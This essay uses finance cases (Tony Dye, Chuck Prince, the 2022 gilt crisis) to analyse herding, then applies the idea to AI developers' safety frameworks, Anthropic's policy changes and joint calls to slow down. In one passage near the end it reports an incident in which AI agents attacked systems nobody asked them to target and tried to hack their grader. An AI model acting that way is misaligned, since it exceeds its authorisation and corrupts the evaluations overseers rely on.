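Outside the laboratory, nobody tells managers the odds of a crash. A few have still refused to hold what their rivals held, and public inquiries have questioned some who went along. Their accounts are direct evidence of their motives, although people who lost a lot of money have reason to remember events in their own favour.

### A manager who sold too early

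Tony Dye was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a London fund management firm owned by the Swiss bank UBS. He was in charge of more than £60 billion at the firm's peak in the mid-1990s, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008). In 1995, when the FTSE 100 index of large British companies was approaching 4,000 points, he began to argue that shares were too expensive. By 1996 he was moving clients' money into cash, about £7 billion of it according to the blog post *Tony Dye* (Mispricing, 2008). Share prices kept rising for more than three years.

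In 1999 Phillips & Drew ranked 66th of 67 institutional fund managers by performance and lost more clients than any other. Memex's *Tony Dye RIP*, which quotes an obituary in the *Telegraph*, reports that the money the firm managed fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion. Dye left in February or March 2000 (accounts differ), a few weeks after the index had peaked at 6,930. By March 2003 the index had fallen below 3,300.

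The obituary estimates that his clients had missed £8.5 billion in gains by the time he left, when the index stood at 6,400. The money he moved into cash explains only about half of that. Before dividends and interest, £7 billion of shares bought at 4,000 points would have grown to £11.2 billion. Much of the rest presumably came from the shares he avoided. Yarrow (2020), in *The dot-com bubble is a warning from the past*, recalls that the FTSE 100 contained two technology, media and telecoms companies at the start of the 1990s and more than 20 by the end. The portfolio of a manager who ignored the sector therefore differed more from the index each year, even if his views stayed the same.

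By March 2003 the same £7 billion of shares would have been worth less than £5.8 billion. Dye's decision to sell had proved right after seven years, but it was wrong over the first four, and many of his clients left before those four years were up.

Mispricing's post says that hundreds of managers who had followed the herd kept their jobs while Dye lost his. The theory predicts this pattern, but the claim comes from a posthumous tribute, and nobody seems to have counted the managers. An employer with no interest in conformity might also have dismissed a manager after such a long run of poor results. With only one manager, rather than the hundreds Chevalier and Ellison had, nobody can tell whether the reason was nonconformity or poor results.

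His employer's plans may have mattered too. In The Hedge Fund Journal's *Tony Dye*, he describes his departure as "partly voluntary" and says that a new boss wanted younger people in charge. Marshall reports in *Cold comfort for Dr Doom* that UBS denied easing him out, though a former member of his team doubted that he went willingly. The journalist Khan Phillips describes how UBS, which wanted to compete globally, later absorbed the firm until little of it remained. These accounts are compatible with the first explanation, since an owner that wants to reorganise a business can more easily remove a manager whose clients are leaving.

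Reputation may partly explain Dye's persistence. The Hedge Fund Journal points out that after taking such a strong stand, the firm could not start buying technology shares without losing all credibility. The older managers in Prendergast and Stole's model stick to earlier decisions for much the same reason. But Dye also seems to have believed what he said. In a profile in The Independent published during his bet against the market, a friend said that Dye had put more of his own money at risk than the friend would have.

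Being proved right helped him only a little. A year after leaving, he set up his own firm. Its main fund grew to about $400 million, then shrank to $70 million.

### Dissent that costs less

Dye had gone against the crowd before and kept his job. According to The Independent's obituary, he was one of the first British managers to sell Japanese shares, in the mid-1980s. The Tokyo market did not peak until December 1989, so he was probably years early there as well. But Japan made up only a small part of a typical British pension fund, so a mistake there could not by itself send a firm to the bottom of the rankings.

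Scott Simon, a managing director at the American investment firm PIMCO, is a later example of a dissenter who kept his job. PIMCO was one of the largest managers of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which pool mortgage securities or other debts and sell investors claims on the pool. The manager chooses what goes into the pool and earns a fee. During the housing boom, PIMCO announced that it would manage no new CDOs, partly because mortgage quality was declining. *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report on the 2008 crisis, quotes Simon telling a conference that "we're not going to hurt accounts or damage our reputation for fees." An executive at a rival, Maxim Group, called this sort of withdrawal "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on payments to investors, and rating agencies downgraded the other six to junk.

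Simon stayed at PIMCO until he retired in 2013. He was much better protected than Dye. The decision was his firm's policy, and it cost PIMCO some fees but didn't make its clients' returns look worse than anyone else's. He therefore had no poor results to explain every quarter. PIMCO also had a large business elsewhere. A small firm that depended on CDO fees would have had to shut down to do the same, and those fees were shrinking. One manager told the Commission that fees had halved on some types of deal, so managers had to take on more deals to earn the same amount.

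Simon said he left the herd because of reputation. PIMCO's other clients would have noticed if its CDOs had failed, even if everyone else's had failed too. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage independence when the people whose opinion matters will still be there after the crash and won't excuse a failure because others shared it.

### Dissenters whom nobody remembers

Dye is famous largely because of when he left. The Asian financial crisis in 1997 and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 nearly proved him right, but central banks cut interest rates and share prices recovered. If he had lost his job in early 1999, a year before the fall, he might be remembered as a manager who misjudged the market. In late 2002 he predicted that British house prices would fall by at least 30 per cent, but they had not done so when he died in March 2008.

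In *Martin Gray's exit*, Ausden (2014) asked whether the departure of another pessimistic British manager was a bad omen, and recalled Dye. No comparable crash followed, and few people now mention Gray. Suppose 40 managers refuse to join a boom, all lose their jobs after trailing for several years, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a crash in any given year. A crash will follow within a year for only about four of them. Those four become well known as lone dissenters who were right, while the other 36 look as though they deserved to lose their jobs.

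Managers who doubt a boom and quietly hold slightly less of the booming assets than their rivals leave even less of a record. The same is true of herding that does no harm, because nobody holds an inquiry when thousands of funds own the same shares and nothing happens. Famous cases therefore can't show how often managers copy others against their own judgement, or how often this ends badly. They can show whether particular people felt pressure to copy, and the best evidence of that comes from a banker who described the pressure before the crisis.

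### The banker who kept dancing

In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would be "complicated" when the music stopped, but that while it was playing, "you've got to get up and dance." *Then and now* (Evans, 2010) dates the interview to 10 July.

In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince says this remark was about lending to private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies, though many people take it to be about mortgages. Banks were competing so hard for this business that the borrowers could dictate terms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In* describes loans that let the borrower pay interest by taking on more debt, and others without the usual limits on the borrower's other debts.

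Prince thought these terms were bad for the banks. He went on lending because he believed no large bank could stop on its own, and he told the Commission that bank chiefs who agreed to stop together would have gone to jail. So at a dinner for bank chiefs in New York, he asked the regulators to order all of them to tighten their lending. Prince confirmed the request, which Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, describes in his memoirs. Paulson dates the dinner to 26 June, two weeks before the interview.

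Chuck Prince thought the loans were bad but made them because others did, which fits the definition of herding unusually well. The Commission's vice-chairman compared him to a lemming. But Prince's reasons were mostly commercial. At a public hearing in April 2010, he said that Citigroup's staff would have left if it had withdrawn, according to Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010).

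Suppose lending on bad terms costs each bank 2 a year, a bank that stops alone loses 5 because staff and clients leave, and no bank loses anything if all of them tighten their terms together. Each bank will keep lending on bad terms, although each would vote for a rule against it. An owner running his own bank would do the same, so we can explain Prince's choice without assuming that he was concerned about how able he looked.

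His request to the regulators also helps to test the rival theories. Bank owners hoping to profit from a joint rescue would not want a regulator to stop the gamble, but a manager afraid of standing out would welcome an order that applied to everyone, because it would spare him the comparison. Prince had reason to fear comparison. 24/7 Wall St.'s opinion piece *Citigroup (C)* (2007) notes that by early 2006 Citigroup's shares had fallen far behind those of Bank of America and JPMorgan, and that investors had long been calling for his removal. Giving up a profitable business would probably have widened the gap.

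It is harder to judge whether a single bank could have stopped. GlobalCapital's *Bank One Pulls Back From Middle Market LBOs; Market Thins* reports that Bank One, which JPMorgan bought in 2004, once suspended its lending for buyouts of mid-sized companies. But Bank One was not alone, because other lenders were becoming more selective at the time.

By 2010 Prince had an obvious interest in saying that nobody could have acted differently. An internal presentation at Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys and guarantees American mortgages, doesn't have that problem because it was made during the boom. Thomas Lund, a senior executive, told colleagues that risk had grown dramatically and that they could either "stay the course" or "meet the market". Staying the course would protect the quality of Fannie Mae's loans, but the company would lose revenue, market share and important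 customers. The board chose to stay the course for the time being, according to *All In*, yet the company's purchases of riskier loans soon grew anyway. Citibank, which sold mortgages to Fannie Mae and so stood to gain if the board changed its mind, had warned the board that staying the course was not an option.

### A different bet brought Citigroup down

The loans Prince was talking about exposed many banks to the same event. When the private equity firm KKR bought the payments company First Data, for example, its lenders included Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. As in Wagner's model, splitting a loan this way makes each bank less vulnerable to the failure of any one borrower but leaves them all with similar portfolios. When investors stopped buying such loans in the summer of 2007, banks across the industry were stuck with them.

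Citigroup's worst losses came instead from the roughly $40 billion of super-senior claims on mortgage CDOs that it had kept. These were the safest claims, whose holders lose money only after everyone below them has lost everything. Prince recalled a document that put the chance of loss at 0.01 per cent, which would have made the expected loss on $40 billion at most $4 million. He said he had not known about these holdings in 2006 or early 2007, and that knowing would have made no difference because "everybody believed" that the claims were safe.

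The bank's leaders did not recognise this tail risk, so they can't have accepted it to avoid standing out. The risk was not entirely shared either. According to Prince, other banks, unlike Citigroup, had sold their super-senior claims. According to minutes of a 2007 meeting of bank supervisors, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted at its hearings, poor communication between Citigroup's businesses was to blame, and senior managers did not fully appreciate the risk of these claims or of the buyout loans. Prince may have known that the terms of the buyout loans were poor without knowing how much the bank could lose on them.

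Three members of the Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, disagreed with its main report. In *Dissenting Statement*, they point out that the credit bubble also occurred in Europe and extended well beyond housing, so the explanation should begin with causes common to both regions. Prince himself blamed low interest rates for the private equity firms' bargaining power. Low rates can explain why every bank faced the same temptation, but not why a chief executive who recognised a bad loan felt unable to refuse it.

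### What happened to the bankers afterwards

Prince's resignation from Citigroup seems to contradict the idea that shared failure protects chief executives. One Saturday in late October 2007, his finance chief told him that a loss they had put at a couple of hundred million dollars might be $8 billion. Prince checked the figures on the Monday and offered to resign the same day. But the crisis had hardly begun, and the loss still looked like a mistake made by Citigroup and a few other banks. According to the 24/7 Wall St. piece, investors were punishing him more for years of trailing his rivals than for the loss itself.

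According to WordDisk's *Charles Prince*, Prince left with a $12.5 million exit bonus and $68 million in shares and options, although he told the Commission that he had kept virtually all his shares while their price fell from over $50 to 97 cents. In March 2010 he had no full-time job but was consulting for a firm in Washington.

Several bank chiefs later described their failure as a shared one. Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008, told Congress that his firm, like many others, had been caught in a "financial tsunami", and called his own decisions "prudent and appropriate" (Fuld 2008). John Mack of Morgan Stanley said that "we as an industry made mistakes" (ABC News 2010). But when Prince apologised that his team, "like so many others", had not seen the collapse coming, politicians from both parties attacked him and a colleague for not taking responsibility,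 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*.

John Thain was running Merrill Lynch when it had to sell itself to Bank of America in 2008, and two years later he became chief executive of the lender CIT. He had joined Merrill only in December 2007, after it had made its worst investments, so his return may show that boards forgive executives who inherit a disaster.

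Less prominent bankers fared better. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana studied senior bankers who had turned home loans into securities in *Do labor markets discipline?* (2019). These bankers were about as likely to keep their jobs, be promoted and find good jobs elsewhere as similar colleagues at the same banks who had not worked on mortgages. Even those who had signed deals with high losses or a lot of misreported information suffered no detectable harm to their careers.

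This is stronger evidence of forgiveness than any single case, but it supports only part of the theory. If employers had been comparing these bankers closely with one another, those who signed the worst deals should have suffered more than the rest. Employers may have excused them all because everyone's mortgages failed, or because they had done what their banks wanted. To tell which, researchers would need to study similar bankers whose deals failed when other bankers' deals did not.

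### Pension funds that all had to sell

In September 2022 a strategy that trustees had adopted to reduce risk forced many British pension schemes to sell the same government bonds, called gilts, in the same few days. A scheme that promises pensions for decades owes more in today's money when interest rates fall. Long-dated gilts rise in value when rates fall, which offsets the increase. Many schemes could not afford both the gilts they needed and the shares they hoped would earn more, so they used funds that borrowed to buy gilts, an approach known as leveraged liability-driven investment.

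Suppose a pension scheme has 80 in assets and owes pensions worth 100. It puts 30 in a fund that borrows another 60 and buys 90 of gilts, and it puts the remaining 50 in other investments. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, gilts with a life of about 20 years fall by roughly 18 per cent. The table shows what happens if the other investments keep their value.

| | Before | After |
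| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of pensions owed | 100 | 82 |
| Scheme's total assets | 80 | 64 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 18 |
| Gilts in the fund | 90 | 74 |
| Fund's own money | 30 | 14 |
| Gilts for every 1 of the fund's own money | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The scheme is slightly better off, but the fund now has too much debt. To restore its original ratio, it must either get another 11 in cash from the scheme or sell about 32 of its 74 in gilts. If many funds sell at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell again.

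On 23 September the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Within days the interest rate on 30-year gilts rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent. Funds that served many small pension schemes were in the most danger because they could not collect cash from all the schemes' trustees in time. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day, and prices recovered sharply that day. While the Bank was buying, the funds raised cash and reduced their debt. The Bank ended the purchases on 14 October, as planned, after buying £19.3 billion.

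Imitation probably does not explain most of the similarity between the schemes. They owed similar pensions, so falling interest rates threatened them in the same way. Accounting rules required employers to report any pension shortfall in their own accounts, with the pensions valued at market interest rates, so employers had a strong reason to want steady figures. A few large consultancies advised many of the trustees, and three asset managers ran most of the strategies. A scheme could have received and followed the same advice without knowing what others were doing, so much of this was spurious herding by Bikhchandani and Sharma's test.

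Career concerns may have had more influence on how much cash the schemes kept ready. Trustees could defend a standard reserve that their adviser recommended, whereas a larger one meant giving up returns every year to guard against a rise in rates that had not happened in decades. Like the margins of Keynes's bankers, these reserves were based on experience. Some schemes had not borrowed and had no need to sell, but their trustees' caution attracted little attention.

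The Bank acted because so many funds were selling at once, as the rescue theory predicts, though this doesn't mean trustees had counted on a rescue. In March 2023 its Financial Policy Committee recommended that the funds be able to withstand a rise in rates of at least 2.5 percentage points. Larger reserves make another round of forced sales less likely, but if every fund keeps close to the same minimum, a rate rise that exhausts one fund's reserve will exhaust many others' at about the same time.

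## What AI developers' policies and statements show about following rivals

Most of what outsiders know about Chuck Prince's motives comes from one interview and from what he told a commission three years later. Frontier AI developers have put more in writing. Several have published how they may respond if a rival takes fewer precautions, and their leaders have explained why they are reluctant to slow down alone. These policies and statements offer a partial test of whether anyone judges the companies against one another, whether failing together would hurt them less than failing alone, and whether they copy one another as a result.

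### Who compares the companies

Investors, customers and job candidates all compare AI developers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was beating OpenAI at its own game and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that candidates also compare the companies on safety, and that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

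A customer choosing between two AI models just wants the better one. Unlike the principal Holmström described, who looks at peers' results to separate an agent's contribution from luck, the customer doesn't care whether the weaker company was unlucky. Companies would therefore watch each other closely even if nobody used the results to judge their chief executives' ability. Many of those executives also founded their companies, which makes them harder to fire than a fund manager, and there are too few AI chief executives for a study like Chevalier and Ellison's.

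### What the safety frameworks allow

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the protections it will apply. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research non-profit, counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors, meaning the risk a model adds given what rivals have already released. The table summarises the wording at that date.

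| Developer | How rivals' models enter the framework |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
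| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it relax its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has acted in this way and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

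Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention rivals' precautions. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but still said some protections would have much less social value if only some companies applied them.

The last three rows are weaker evidence of following rivals. Microsoft and Amazon describe how they estimate a model's danger, and neither mentions weakening protections because a competitor has done so. Meta's definition of "critical" could have that effect indirectly. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would meet the definition, because the harm could still occur through the other model.

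The six companies introduced or broadened these references between October 2024 and April 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, when a promise they had made to governments at a summit in Seoul fell due, and this shared deadline explains the timing even if they did not copy one another. However, Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many companies did model their frameworks on Anthropic's.

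A clause that allows a company to follow a rival mainly shows what the company thinks it could defend in public, and is not evidence that the company has followed one.

### When a rival's lapse makes one's own seem harmless

Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning in their frameworks. They argue that protecting a model achieves little if a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's equally capable, unprotected model.

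Williams and colleagues object that a company can seldom establish this. It would have to know what protections the rival uses, some of which are secret or invisible from outside. It would also have to know what the rival's model can do, and developers find even their own models hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

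Even with perfect information, two unprotected models can be more dangerous than one. A terrorist may not know about the rival's model, may find it difficult to use, or may get more help from the two together than from either alone. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models, whatever rivals do. And if each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of the two escapes is nearly 2 per cent.

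Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose six companies each twice accept a change that raises total risk by 5 per cent, each time comparing the new level of risk only with the level just before the change. After twelve changes, total risk is 80 per cent higher, although nobody has approved an increase of more than 5 per cent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe how risk can rise faster, when one company abandons its safeguards and several others relax theirs in response.

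OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its own protections. If the least careful company has protections rated 40 out of 100, a company bound by that promise could drop from 80 to 41, but no lower. The least careful company would still roughly determine everyone else's level of protection. European transport regulators use a comparison with the opposite effect, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

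If the companies mean what they write, these clauses describe neither a cascade nor reputational herding. A rival's careless release changes how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. It isn't evidence to OpenAI that safeguards are unnecessary, in the way that an earlier purchase is evidence to Claire that an investment is good. None of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason, though Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters.

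One way to check the stated reason is to see which safeguards a company relaxes. The argument about total risk may apply to help with weapons, because people can get that help elsewhere, but it hardly applies to accidents among the company's own users. A company that relaxed its protections against accidents because a rival had would need another motive.

### Anthropic's policy after February 2026

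In 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened this exception into the clause in the table above. Many readers nonetheless believed that Anthropic had promised to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that the exception, in a footnote, made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

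In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. The current version, 3.4, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice leaves all of them worse off. If one developer paused while others went on releasing weakly protected models, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would lose the means to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed the policy in anticipation of what rivals might do.

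Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep its protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is only a recommendation. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors.

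| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong protections | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
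| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak protections. Anthropic thinks a pause would do harm in that situation, but it is also when a race would be most dangerous. Williams and Freund say Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to start with strong future protections and lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker protections and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

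The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research roughly doubles the pace of progress. The July revision clarifies that the second test requires an actual acceleration. A model doesn't qualify if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, however much slower progress would have been without them.

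The three commitments are the same in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as in version 3.0. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but described this as mostly a clarification. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. These reviews could also matter to competitors, because a company can match a rival's precautions only if it knows what they are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies.

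The last row of the table describes copying that makes an industry safer. Anthropic has promised to try to match rivals' better protections mainly when doing so adds little expense or delay. If a rival invents a better filter that costs no more to run, for example, Anthropic will try to match it. The commitment doesn't apply if the better protection costs much more, or if the rival achieves it by taking six extra months.

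Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but later viewed it more favourably. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they agree that the collective action problem is real, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not have kept. They also welcome the commitment to match rivals' better protections and the regular risk reports, although these still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

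The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a danger threshold, because it might then have had to adopt very costly protections or pause. Rajan's bankers had a similar reason to hide loan losses until other banks admitted theirs.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gained 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated research could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development everywhere at once.

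Prince made much the same request when he asked regulators to tighten lending at all the banks. The employees, however, were arguing against their employers' immediate commercial interests, and each probably took less risk by signing with more than a thousand others than by objecting alone. Even people who want their companies to behave differently may therefore find it easier to say so as part of a large group.

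Their employers followed on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m., Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the responses. Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m.

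The sequence looks like a cascade, or like people saying what they already thought once someone else had risked saying it first. But all four leaders were also under the same political pressure. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Endorsing an essay also required little of the leaders. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

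The only step Amodei had committed Anthropic to taking on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). This is a clear case of one company following another towards more caution, though at much less commercial cost than slowing down. Amodei thought that limiting the rate of progress would require coordination, some forms of which are legally difficult without government support. Prince had described a similar legal obstacle for banks. Altman, however, said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

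The September essay also touches on whether a failure matters less when it is shared. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He argued that every company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

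This could help OpenAI by making its failure look less unusual. It could also hurt all the companies, because legislators who believe the whole industry has the same problem have a reason to restrict every company in it. In Yildirim's model, a shared failure counts against each agent when employers attribute it to a shortcoming the agents have in common. The documents don't show which effect was stronger. Finding out would require comparing how customers, investors and employees treat a company that has an incident alone with how they treat one whose rivals have had similar incidents.

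### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further on its own by delaying pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

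Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it if the delay held back all its work. Delaying one training run would hold back less, because researchers can continue to improve existing models and prepare the next one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to study a different measure, a wait between training a new AI model and using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days.

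| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| A longer wait for every new model | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later, for 60 days |

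Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay gave up much less of Anthropic's lead than Amodei's comparison suggests. The delay could still have been worthwhile, since its main purpose was to have better security and alignment in place before training began, which the number of days gained doesn't measure.

The announcement therefore departs from the herd, but only modestly. Two readers of StanislavKrym's post raised possibilities that outsiders can't easily check. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage, as it would have done anyway. The other wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, in which case Anthropic was less alone than it appeared.

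Differing from its rivals may also have helped Anthropic. If responsible practices attract good recruits, as Amodei believes, a visible delay brings some of the benefit that forecasters get from a bold prediction under their own name. Karpf stressed that Anthropic was winning the race when it first called for a slowdown. Even a company that cared only about staying ahead could slow down to protect a comfortable lead, just as leading funds cut their risk. However, Amodei also wants evaluators inside every company and laws that would bind Anthropic, which goes beyond protecting a lead.

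### Wanting to win and not wanting to stand out

Leaders of technology companies have said that investing too little in AI worries them more than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. In a Bloomberg interview the same month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that many companies might be building more than they needed. He still thought their decisions were rational, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei, who calls for a slower pace, faced the same concern in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, where the interview covered whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power, given how soon he expected AI to become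 extremely capable.

If building too much would cost a company 10 and falling behind would cost it 50, it should build whenever the chance of needing the capacity is more than one in six. Every company could make this calculation separately and spend heavily, even if none feared being blamed for acting differently from its rivals. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so fear of being fired is unlikely to explain his spending.

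This is racing, or trying to win, and it can look exactly like herding to avoid being singled out. Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop AI fast or carefully, and going fast lowers a company's payoff by 2. Racers compete for a prize worth 10. Each has an even chance of winning if they go at the same speed, but if their speeds differ, the faster one wins 80 per cent of the time. Herders have no prize to win, but each loses 4 if their choices differ.

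| This company's choice and its rival's | Value to a racer | Value to a herder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go fast | 3 | −2 |
| It goes carefully, its rival fast | 2 | −4 |
| It goes fast, its rival carefully | 6 | −6 |
| Both go carefully | 5 | 0 |

A company that is racing and a company that is herding will both go fast as long as their rival does. Both would be better off if everyone went carefully, so both would welcome a rule that bound everyone. We therefore can't tell from Prince's request to the regulators, the employees' statement or Amodei's call for legislation whether a company is racing or herding.

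If a rival slows down, a racer goes fast to take the lead, while a herder slows down too. Anthropic's delay is therefore a useful test, and how other companies handle their own training runs in early 2027 will be better evidence than what they wrote in September. Even then, a company might slow down because it inferred that Anthropic had discovered a danger, as in a cascade. It would help to know whether the company had learned anything new about its own models in the meantime.

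What companies do in secret could also help distinguish herding from racing, because a herder has no reason to copy when nobody can see its choice, while a racer still cares about speed. If companies matched each other's precautions for public models but neglected them for models only their own staff used, that would suggest concern for appearances. Racers should also be willing to try an unusual technical approach if it might put them ahead, while herders should avoid one even if it looked promising.

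Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its example encourages others to join both races. He thinks Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, and if so, rivals who copy them will be inadequately protected too.

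### Whether custom protects a company in court

An American appeals court ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that following the common practice of its rivals does not give a company a complete defence. Two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have warned them. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

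Custom still offers some protection, because it is evidence of what is reasonable. In many American states it has traditionally counted for more in medicine, where doctors could often defend themselves by showing that they had followed accepted practice. In Hand's case, some tugs carried radios, and he concluded that their owners "were right, and the others too slack". A company can more easily defend omitting a precaution when no competitor has taken it. If one AI developer shows that a safeguard works at a reasonable cost, an injured person's lawyer can ask why the others didn't use it. Companies therefore have a legal reason to resent an unusually careful rival, and to catch up with it.

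Following a careless rival could make a company's legal position worse. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that adopts a safeguard and later removes it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The same reasoning would undermine a developer's claim that its model made no difference because a rival's was just as dangerous.

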